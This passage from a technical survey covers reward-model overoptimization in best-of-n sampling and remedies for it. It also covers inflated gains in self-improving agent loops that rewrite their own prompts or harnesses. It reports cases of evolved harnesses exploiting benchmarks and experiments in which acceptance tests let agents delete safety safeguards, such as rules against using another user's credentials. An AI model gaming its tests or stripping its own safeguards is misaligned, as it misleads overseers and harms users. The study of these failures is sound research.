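Measuring such a curve with human judges would take a very large number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They used 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers from this "gold" model to train and check smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and looked up the gold score of each selected answer.

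The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the gain from best-of-n:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that its predictions agreed with results at n up to 60,000. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Under the formula, if quality peaked at n = 100, it would not return to its starting level until n was about 5 million.

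Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers did little to change where the peak came.

Gao and colleagues also derived the regression formula from the first section, with the proxy score as S and the gold score as T. It holds exactly for normal errors, and approximately for small bounded errors of any shape when quality is normal. Since the formula rules out a decline in the gold score, they concluded that their proxies had other kinds of error, which they suspected came from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher even when they are already too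 long. On their interpretation of the fitted curve, the ordinary winner's curse makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy's own score, and unfamiliar answers account for most of β, but they did not measure the two effects separately.

The gold score is also only a stand-in for what people want, because it comes from a larger reward model. These experiments show how far a proxy departs from that model, but they don't measure any difference between the model and what people want.

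In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how the best n depends on the amount of training data. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. The first two therefore fit that proxy about equally well, but √(log M) fit the larger proxies better.

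Their theory explains why progress is so slow. If true quality is normal with standard deviation σ, no way of using the comparisons can improve the average answer by more than

σ × √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the KL divergence reaches about log(pM), more selection cannot raise this limit. Since KL is roughly log n − 1, n should grow about in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer who doubles the training data could therefore try doubling n, but the theory doesn't say what n to start from, because nobody knows p.

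### Finding the turning point

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point where the decline begins. Beyond it, the expected true reward is lower than at the threshold, while the average proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. The paper presents the decline as a winner's curse, but by the arithmetic above, the winner's curse alone would only slow the improvement.

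Their main theorem is that, under best-of-n and several related methods, the expected value of any bounded true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The expected reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily.

The theorem is too strong as stated. If the average quality at score percentile u is 1.082u − 1.922u² + u³, the expected quality of the best of n answers peaks near n = 2, dips near n = 10 and then rises again. The proof applies a result about sign changes to a function that varies with n, which the result does not allow. The conclusion does hold when average quality has at most one turning point as the score rises, which includes the most important case here, where quality improves up to some score and then gets worse. A developer who isn't sure that this condition holds should measure quality over the whole range of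 n, because a search that stops at the first peak could miss a better setting.

HedgeTune, the tuning method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. The true scores could come from a stronger model that would cost too much to run on every answer. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds the n at which the slope of the expected true reward is zero:

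∫ q(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

where q(u) is the average true reward at percentile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, where q(u) = u − u^50/2, the equation reduces to n + 50 = 5(n + 1), so n is 11.25 and the developer would draw 11 answers. The true reward measured at the chosen n is itself a selected score, so an honest estimate of it needs a held-out test.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice ignores the scores, and at very large λ it is ordinary best-of-n. The best λ is the one at which proxy percentile and true reward are uncorrelated among the answers chosen. If the correlation is positive, a larger λ would improve the true reward, and if it is negative, λ is already too large.

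Soft best-of-n has two settings to choose, so Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which has only one. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and returns the best of that many answers. For any average proxy score, its KL divergence is within about 0.007 of the lowest possible.

One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt. The researchers set the true reward equal to the proxy score except among the highest-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the proxy score rose. When only the top 5% of answers had this fault, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n, starting at about n = 50. This shows how much a small fault at the top can reduce the true reward, but the researchers built the fault in themselves.

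A more realistic experiment used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The gold model was AlpacaRM, an existing reward model trained on human preferences. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. In runs where quality peaked and then fell, tuning n or λ recovered the peak. In runs where the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best λ was zero, so the developer would do better to ignore the proxy.

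### When wrong answers have more variable scores

For problems with a right answer, quality has only two values, correct and incorrect, and best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study this as a comparison between the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers.

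Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of incorrect answers are normal with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of many draws from a normal distribution is roughly its mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. When n is small, the means largely decide the contest. When n is large, the standard deviations do. So if correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and eventually falls towards zero. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate crossover:

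n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

This is the effect that the previous section described for normal errors whose spread depends on true value.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. In the three sets of answers for which they give detailed figures, correct answers always scored higher on average than incorrect ones, and under five of the six reward models the scores of incorrect answers always varied more. Of the individual problems, 71% met both conditions for an eventual decline.

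Reward models that meet the conditions can differ widely in when the decline comes, as two that scored the same set of school maths answers show. RAMO gave correct answers a mean score of −2.8 with a variance of 0.49, and incorrect ones a mean of −4 with a variance of 1.4. Under the formula, its crossover comes at roughly 20 answers. A Skywork reward model gave correct answers a mean of 11 with a variance of 22, and incorrect ones a mean of 5.7 with a variance of 28. It also meets the conditions, but its crossover is above 10^16 answers, which nobody would ever reach.

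Averages over a test set can hide the decline. With the smallest Skywork model, overall accuracy rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192. On the problems where more answers did harm, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. That fall is partly due to selection, because these problems were singled out after their accuracy fell, and the result at n = 8,192 depends largely on which few answers in a fixed pool of 10,000 happened to score highest.

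Yano and colleagues use the formula to decide when to stop drawing answers. After at least 32 answers, their method fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores and treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops if the other curve is wider and the number of answers has passed the estimated crossover. The method needs no labels, but it assumes that the reward model scores correct answers higher on average, which was false for 11% of problems.

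With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and a planned budget of 8,192 answers, early stopping used 32% fewer answers but raised overall accuracy only from 34.3% to 35.0%. On the problems with a decline, it raised accuracy from 5.7% to 11.6%, but it often stopped too late or not at all, and the best of just 32 answers would have been right 19.0% of the time.

### Lowering the scores of unusual answers

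Drawing fewer answers loses good high-scoring answers as well as overrated ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to separate the two kinds with a method they call caution, which subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that appears unusual for the reward model.

The method measures how unusual an answer is by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network's predictions are accurate for answers like those in its training data and tend to be poor for others. The method then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score, which is the reward minus λ times the squared prediction error. Training the network requires prompts and the language model's answers to them, but no labels.

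Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
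| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak, which tuning n alone could not have done. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most ordinary answer worked best. The reward model made the selection worse there, and the penalty helped mainly by outweighing the reward.

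Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the answer not following the required format. A correct answer in the right format went from 976th to first. A penalty on unusual answers will be less useful on tasks where the best answers are unusual.

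The predictor also has to be imperfect. A larger network reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately but selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger network also being accurate on unusual answers. Using a random network's representations instead of the reward model's cut accuracy at n = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9%, even with the best λ for the random network.

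### Voting among many winners

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) instead aims to stop any one overrated answer from deciding the outcome. The method draws N answers once, then forms many random subsets of m answers from them, with repeats allowed. In each subset, the final result of the highest-scoring answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, counts as one vote. The method then selects the result with the most votes.

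The votes can be calculated without drawing the subsets. With answers ranked from lowest score to highest, the one at rank k gets a share (k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m of the votes. With N = 128 and m = 11, the top answer gets about 8%, so an overrated answer cannot win unless other high-scoring answers agree with it. If m equaled N, the top answer would get at least 63%, so the method would be the same as best-of-n. Setting m to about √N worked nearly as well as the best choice of m.

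At N = 128, combining votes with reward scores beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of test, language model and reward model. The largest gain on MATH-500 was from 51.6% to 62.9%, with Llama 3.1 8B and the reward model ArmoRM. But in that case a plain majority vote, without any reward model, reached 60.7%, and a vote weighted by reward also reached 62.9%. Most of the improvement came from voting, and little from this particular way of combining votes with scores.

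A theorem in the same paper shows when voting helps. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and let c be the ratio between the chance that a correct answer exceeds a very high score and the chance that an incorrect one does. If c settles at a limit as the score rises, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches

c × p / (1 − p + c × p)

If a reward model gives correct answers to a true-or-false question one extra point and adds an exponential error with a mean of 1 to every answer, then c is e, about 2.72. When 30% of answers are correct, the accuracy of best-of-n never exceeds 54%, however many answers it draws. Voting on a large enough sample is right almost every time, because the correct result is the more likely winner. When only 20% are correct, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches 40%, while voting is almost always wrong because the incorrect result is now the more likely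 winner.

### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller n, tuned with HedgeTune | Proxy scores and true scores for a sample of answers | One n for all prompts, though the peak differs between them |
| Early stopping | Scores for at least 32 answers to the prompt | Assumes that correct answers score higher on average |
| Soft best-of-n | Proxy scores and true scores for a sample of answers | Treats all answers with the same score alike |
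| Penalty for unusual answers | Unlabelled prompts and access to the reward model's internals | Also penalises good answers that are unusual |
| Majority of the Bests | Scores for the answers to the prompt | Works only when answers have a final result to vote on |

If the only problem is the ordinary winner's curse, drawing fewer answers makes the chosen answer worse on average. In the normal example, going from 16 answers to 4 reduces the overstatement from 6.2 points to 3.6, but it reduces the real gain by as much. Choosing more randomly has the same drawback. These two remedies make sense only if quality declines among the highest-scoring answers, and a developer can find that out only by getting true scores for some of them.

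A penalty or a vote can improve on the best n because it considers how familiar an answer looks or how many other answers agree with it, which the score leaves out. Voting is easier to adopt for maths and multiple-choice questions. It doesn't apply to most of the answers that matter for safety, such as advice or a reply to a harmful request, because two good replies rarely share a final result that a program could count. The penalty doesn't need a shared result. Yu and colleagues expect it to carry over to safety tasks, but they tested it only on reasoning problems.

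## Agents that keep a change when a small test improves

A self-improving agent changes its own instructions, tools or code, scores the new version on a small test, and keeps the change if the score goes up. The next change starts from that version and has to beat its score, usually on the same test items. If the test overrates a change, the mistake therefore carries over into later versions, whereas a reward model that overrates an answer gives the user one bad answer.

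*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures how far the scores in such a loop differ from true performance. In the main experiments, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrites its own system prompt, the instruction it receives before every task. The prompt starts as a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model reads the current prompt, a description of the task and four mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop scores each version on n test items, and the best one replaces the current prompt if it gets more items right.

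The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and the GSM8K maths problems. Hu and Tang also measured every loop on 600 held-out items. In some runs they scored every rewrite on those items, including those the loop rejected.

### Two selections in each generation

The loop decides by the measured gain, which is a rewrite's score minus the current version's score on the same items. It has three parts:

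measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

The shared error comes from the current version, which is used in all four comparisons. If it happens to do badly on these items, all four rewrites look good. In Hu and Tang's data, the shared error accounted for about half of the error variance.

Let s be the standard deviation of the true gains among the rewrites in one generation, and let u be the standard deviation of their own errors. The reliability within the generation is then r = s²/(s² + u²). On average, the best-scoring of K rewrites overstates its true gain by

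(1 − r) × √(s² + u²) × κ + mean shared error

where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, or 1.03 for four rewrites. The first term is the best-of-N formula again, which an error common to all four rewrites doesn't affect. On a fresh set of test items, the shared error averages zero.

Suppose true gains vary by 7 points, the error in a gain measured on 16 items has a standard deviation of 10 points, and half of the error variance is shared. The best rewrite's measured gain then overstates its true gain by about 5 points. With 256 items, the standard deviation of the error falls to 2.5 points and the overstatement to 0.4.

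That is the overstatement of the best rewrite whether or not the loop accepts it. The loop accepts it only if the measured gain is positive, which is a second selection and makes the bias larger. Take a single rewrite that lowers accuracy by e points, and let the error of its measured gain also have a standard deviation of e. Over all tests of this rewrite, the error averages zero. But the loop accepts the rewrite only when the error exceeds e, which happens 16% of the time, and normal errors above that point average

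e × φ(1)/(1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 1.53e

If e is 10 points, an accepted rewrite appears to gain 5.3 points on average but actually loses 10. With four rewrites this harmful, and half the error variance shared, the loop accepts one in about 37% of generations. If it drew fresh test items each time, it would lose an average of 3.7 points per generation, even though every accepted change appeared to improve the score.

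The shared error also helps decide whether the winner's gain is above zero, so among accepted changes it no longer averages zero.

### Most rewrites after the first were harmful

The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often improved it, especially on TREC, where at least 75% of first rewrites were better than the original. In later generations, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. On average, a later rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. These figures changed little when a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

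When the average rewrite is 10 points worse than the current version, a threshold of "better than the current version" is far above the pool's average.

Hu and Tang checked the formula by using some of the held-out items to choose the best rewrite in each generation, then measuring it on the rest. With 16 items, the winner's real lead over the other rewrites was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. The normal model predicted this share with an average error of 0.064, which fell to 0.034 when they used the actual, more skewed distribution of effects.

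### The preregistered runs

Hu and Tang wrote down their main hypotheses before running a second set of experiments, with eight runs for each combination of model, task and rule. They now drew the mistakes shown to the model from a separate pool, so the number of test items affected only the scoring. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for the rule of keeping any improvement.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 256 items |
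|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

In the study's clearest result, the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

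The other hypotheses had less support. A larger test gave better final instructions on TREC, as predicted, but not detectably on GSM8K. In the exploratory runs, loops with 16 items had made the model 5.4 points worse on Banking77, and Hu and Tang predicted another loss. The new runs lost only 0.6 points, which is within the noise, and half of them lost nothing, but their scores on the loop's own items rose by 12.5 points. The main problem with these loops was therefore an inflated estimate of improvement, and they seldom made the model much worse.

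Both test sizes let harmful changes through. Across the four settings, 19 of the 69 changes accepted with 16 items lowered held-out accuracy, as did 49 of the 150 accepted with 256. But big losses were less frequent with the larger test. Accuracy fell by at least 1.8 points, about the error of the held-out measurement, after 19% of the changes accepted with 16 items and 11% of those accepted with 256.

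### Newer models and two prompt optimisers

Because a one-sentence instruction is easy to improve on and Qwen2.5 is an old model, Hu and Tang repeated the loop with Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction that the model had written in an earlier run. They also tested two published prompt optimisers, using Qwen3.5-4B for the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the instructions. GEPA builds up a pool of instructions by having a model analyse failed attempts, and returns the instruction that scores best on a fixed validation set. MIPROv2 writes a set of instructions at the start and then searches among them, also by validation score.

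The table compares the gain on the items used for selection (the reported gain) with the gain on the 600 held-out items (the real gain), in percentage points.

| Method and task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop from a competent instruction, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop from a competent instruction, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
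| GEPA from one sentence, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA from one sentence, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong instruction, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong instruction, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, GEPA's validation scores overstated its gains by 19 to 26 points, but its real gains were about as large as with 256 items. Scoring a candidate on fewer items uses less of the budget, so on the same budget GEPA built a pool of 91 instructions with 16 items and only 9 with 256. A small test can therefore be reasonable for searching even when it measures the result poorly. For MIPROv2, which chose from nearly the same instructions in both cases, the larger set doubled the real gain on TREC. On Banking77, MIPROv2's scores overstated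 its gain by 6.6 points with 16 items and 2.4 with 256, but five runs were too few to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

The normal model predicted how GEPA's overstatement would change with the size of the validation set, but large overstatements were 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted size. The original paper, *GEPA* (2025), reports accuracy on separate test sets, so this doesn't count against its published results.

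### Agents that rewrite their own code

Hu and Tang tested only instructions. Other groups have let models rewrite the whole harness (the prompts, tools and control code around a fixed model) and also found that much of the measured gain disappears on new tasks. In *VHarness-SRSI*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 improve a harness for answering questions about videos. In one run, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on the 450 validation questions, but the final harness was 5.0 points better than the first on 2,250 held-out questions.

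Only part of such a gap is a winner's curse. Lin and colleagues divide each measured gain into the true gain, fit to the particular validation questions, luck in the current version's score, and remaining noise. Fit is possible when the model that writes the changes has access to the questions. In another of their experiments, the gap between validation and held-out accuracy averaged 2.0 points when that model received only some usage counts and which answers were right, and 3.2 points when it also received the questions and video frames.

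Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, looked for shortcuts in the evolved code. In 21 settings with significant gains on the tasks used for the search, an average of 54% of the gain came from features that exploited the benchmark, and another 14% from using more computation per task. In one case, the evolved harness was a 503-line program that solved simulated household tasks with fixed rules and never called the language model. Gains from such a shortcut are not due to luck and would survive any number of retests on similar tasks.

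Two of Ding and colleagues' coding results look more like luck. Scores on the search tasks rose by 8.3 and 12.5 points, and they found neither a shortcut nor extra computation to explain the gains, but both harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, although a shortcut they missed could too. Their significance test wouldn't have detected the winner's curse, because it compared the winner with the original without correcting for the winner having been picked as the best of many.

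### When the same test items are used again

The formula for the best of K rewrites assumes fresh test items in each generation. Most real loops reuse the same items, so the current version has already done well on them.

Suppose the current version's true accuracy is 60%, but it got 12 of the loop's 16 items right, or 75%. A new version with a true accuracy of 70% would typically get about 11 right, and the loop would then reject it even though it is 10 percentage points more accurate. The current version's lucky score becomes a hidden threshold for its successors, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in.

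The threshold is lower if the current version's luck carries over to its successors. A rewrite of the current instruction will often give the same answers, including the lucky ones. How much of the current version's advantage carries over has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from the formula.

Several of Hu and Tang's results are consistent with lock-in. In the preregistered runs with 16 items, the current version's score was overstated, relative to the starting instruction's, by 7.6 points in the first three generations and by 13.6 in the last ten. Changes accepted in the first generation, when the test items were still fresh, overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average. The model predicted an average of 9.0, though it was off by 4 to 6 points in some settings. Changes accepted later, against a version that the loop had already selected, overstated their gains by only 5.2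 points, while the model for fresh items predicted 9.7. This is what one would expect if a successor's luck first had to make up for the luck already in the current version's score.

It is less clear that the hidden threshold makes the loop miss real improvements. In exploratory runs with 256 items, the share of rewrites that looked better than the current version fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in the last ten. The share that were better on the held-out items fell only to 16%, which suggests that the loop was missing good changes. But only 2.3% of the late rewrites were better by more than the error of the held-out measurement.

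In one experiment, Hu and Tang drew new test items in every generation, which removes the hidden threshold. Over three runs, the loop accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and 39% of them were harmful instead of 25%. The final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3. Three runs on one task aren't conclusive, and the runs with new items also produced fewer usable rewrites per generation. Still, a threshold that rejects most changes could well help when most changes are harmful.

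Li's *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theoretical work on whether a loop should store the current version's score or measure it again at every comparison. If errors have no upper limit, a stored score can keep rising forever, regardless of true quality. In a simulation where the error was as large as the natural spread in quality, the stored score was too high by 2.0 standard deviations of quality after 32 evaluations and by 3.6 after 8,192. Even so, the loop that stored its score reached higher true quality at every budget. At 8,192 evaluations it was 3.5 standard deviations above the average of unselected rewrites, while the loop that measured again had levelled off at 1.1, because measuring again gives every weaker rewrite a new chance to win by luck. When Li tried both methods with a real language model, storing the score gave no advantage within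 400 evaluations.

*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) proves a result of this kind for a simple search over strings of N bits, where the score is the number of ones before the first zero. If half of all evaluations misread one bit, a search that keeps its old scores still needs at most about 6N² steps on average. If it rescores them instead, the search becomes impractically slow unless the error rate shrinks almost as fast as 1/N². In this problem, the search can overcome a lucky score fairly easily by finding a string whose true score is that high, but a language model whose rewrites are nearly all harmful can't do this as easily.

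Neither theoretical model matches Hu and Tang's loops exactly, because the models add new error to each candidate, while the loops test all candidates on the same items. The models and the experiment on fresh items suggest that reusing a test distorts reported progress much more than it hinders actual progress. Hu and Tang don't claim to have isolated lock-in as a cause.

### Stricter rules over whole runs

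A stricter rule did better than simple acceptance on single decisions. Hu and Tang replayed individual choices with 16 fresh test items. Keeping any change that improved the test score lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points on average. A Bayesian threshold calibrated on earlier runs did 0.77 points better per decision, mainly because it accepted changes in 8% of cases instead of 44%. About 59% of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

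The advantage disappeared over whole runs. In the preregistered experiments with 16 items, the Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points below simple acceptance (95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above). A rule that picks the winner on half of the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half ended 1.6 points below simple acceptance, a difference that could be due to chance. On TREC, a conventional significance test ended 7.4 points below simple acceptance for the smaller model and 12.3 points below for the larger one.

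The significance test failed because 16 items rarely give enough evidence that a change helps. In eight runs of the smaller model on TREC, the test accepted two changes, neither of them harmful, whereas simple acceptance accepted 22, four of them harmful. But the early rewrites on TREC brought large real gains, and a rule that requires significance misses most of them. The anytime-valid test that *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposed for such loops needs at least eight more wins than losses, which a 16-item test seldom provides.

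*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a much larger test of 2,000 to 10,000 examples, in loops that improved a conventional machine-learning classifier. Under existing acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. The paper's own rule reduced this to zero. Final performance was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives, so the rule made each accepted change more trustworthy but did not improve the end result.

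### An audit with 64 new items

A loop can get an unbiased estimate of its progress without changing its acceptance rule. After 19 generations, Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items not used in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 items had already used to score rewrites. Across 151 runs, they compared the estimated gains with the gains on 300 other held-out items.

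| Estimate of the gain | Average error (points) | Typical size of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Loop's own 16 items | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Loop's own 16 items, after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 new items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 new items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 new items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The audit with 64 items removed the average bias, but its typical error (the root-mean-square error, which counts both bias and scatter) was about 6 points, nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2. An audit of this size is large enough to expose a claimed 25-point improvement that is really 2 points, but too small to show whether a 3-point improvement is real. Hu and Tang estimate that a developer would need a few hundred items for that.

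Shrinkage requires no extra evaluations and also removed most of the average bias. But depending on the model and task, the adjusted gains were still up to 8.5 points too low or 5.8 points too high. The adjustment uses differences between rewrites in the same generation, so it can't detect the error they all share.

The loop's own score can be more accurate than an audit. Loops with 256 items had a typical error of 4.7 points in their own estimates, smaller than that of a 64-item audit, although those estimates were still 1.8 points too high on average. The audit items also remain unbiased only while nobody selects on them. A developer who reruns the loop until the audit looks good is using the audit as another acceptance gate. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between the winning prompt's score and the performance to expect from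 running the whole search again and using its result on new data.

Hu and Tang's evidence comes from short instructions, three tasks with automatic right-or-wrong scoring, and models of at most 27 billion parameters. They measured only accuracy and did not test agents that act over many steps, where chance differences between attempts would add error. The same arithmetic applies to a score for safe behaviour, but the effects may differ in size because they depend on how often changes are harmful and how noisy the safety test is. An accuracy score also won't show the loss of a safeguard that no test item exercises.

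## Acceptance tests that let safeguards disappear

The harness of a self-improving agent often contains safety rules as well as tips for solving tasks, and the agent may edit both. If a safety rule slows the agent down, deleting it raises the task score, and that gain can be real. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) therefore separates such deletions from those that pass the acceptance test by luck, as many of the harmful rewrites in Hu and Tang's loops do.

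### Two environments with four safeguards each

In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, an agent runs errands for one user and keeps notes of login details. In the trap tasks, the note for one app holds another user's working password, which the task never requires. The harness has four written safeguards:

- Owner label: every note starts with the name of the user it belongs to.
- Match rule: use a password from the notes only if it matches the current user's own.
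- Account check: after logging in, confirm that the account is the current user's.
- General rule: use only the current user's credentials, and never act on anyone else's account.

Harm means doing anything further while logged in as the other user, or changing that user's account.

In OpsSim, a simulated operations service, the agent handles tickets for deleting stale entries. In the trap tasks, the notes include a suggested shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. The four safeguards are instructions to stay within the ticket's scope, ask the owner before deleting, use administrator rights only after a permission error, and do a dry run before any wildcard deletion.

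So and colleagues measured the harm for all 16 combinations of safeguards in each environment, then ran 411 loops under ten acceptance rules, mostly for eight generations. In 393 loops, the proposal in each generation was to delete one randomly chosen safeguard. These loops show how a gate handles deletions, but not how often agents would propose them. In the other 18 loops, a model rewrote the text freely. The gate usually compared the old and new harness on a fresh batch of 40 tasks, about four of which were traps. The main model was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

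| Rule | Accepts the new harness if |
|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | It solves more tasks in the batch |
| Split-half | It does no worse on either half of the batch and better on at least one |
| Paired test | It solves significantly more tasks, at the 5% level |
| Harm veto | It solves more tasks and does no new harm on the batch's trap tasks |
| Large harm audit | It solves more tasks, does harm in at most 5% of 120 extra trap runs, and does no new harm |
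| Margin check | It solves more tasks, and harm stays at or below 5% when any one remaining safeguard is removed |

The split-half rule is a simpler version of the one in *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which applies its rule in a loop that also repeats noisy runs.

### Masked deletions and margin

By So and colleagues' definition, a harness is protected if it does harm in at most 5% of trap tasks. A deletion is masked if the harness is protected both before and after it, because another safeguard still blocks the harm. The margin is the smallest number of further deletions that would make the harness unprotected.

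With DeepSeek, either the owner label or the match rule is enough by itself, and the other two safeguards are not. The full harness therefore has a margin of 2. (If both are gone, the remaining two safeguards let through 5.8% harm, so a limit of 10% would have made the margin 3.)

One AppWorld loop used the harm veto and accepted three deletions in a row:

1. It deleted the account check, and the margin stayed at 2.
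2. It deleted the owner label, and the margin fell to 1, because only the match rule was now enough by itself.
3. It deleted the general rule, and the margin stayed at 1.

The gate then rejected five attempts to delete the match rule. In the final test, this harness did harm in 2.5% of runs, compared with none for the original. When So and colleagues ran it with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, it did harm in 57.5% of runs, while the original still did none.

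The veto was unlikely to detect the loss. Harm after a masked deletion is at most 5%, so four trap tasks have at most a 19% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.95⁴). The new harm averaged 1.6%, which four tasks would reveal about 6% of the time. Deletions that left the harness unprotected added 42%, which four tasks would reveal about 89% of the time.

### Deletions that pass by luck

Let g be the true gain in the share of tasks solved, σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two harnesses on a single task, and n the number of tasks. The measured gain has a standard error of σ/√n, so the true gain is z = g√n/σ standard errors. In the normal approximation, the chances of acceptance are

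simple acceptance: Φ(z)

paired test at the 5% level: Φ(z − 1.645)

A deletion that makes no difference to success has z = 0, so it passes about half the time under simple acceptance and 5% of the time under the paired test. The real rates are lower because ties fail and the exact test is stricter than the approximation. Edits that changed nothing passed 40% of the time under simple acceptance and 1.3% under the paired test.

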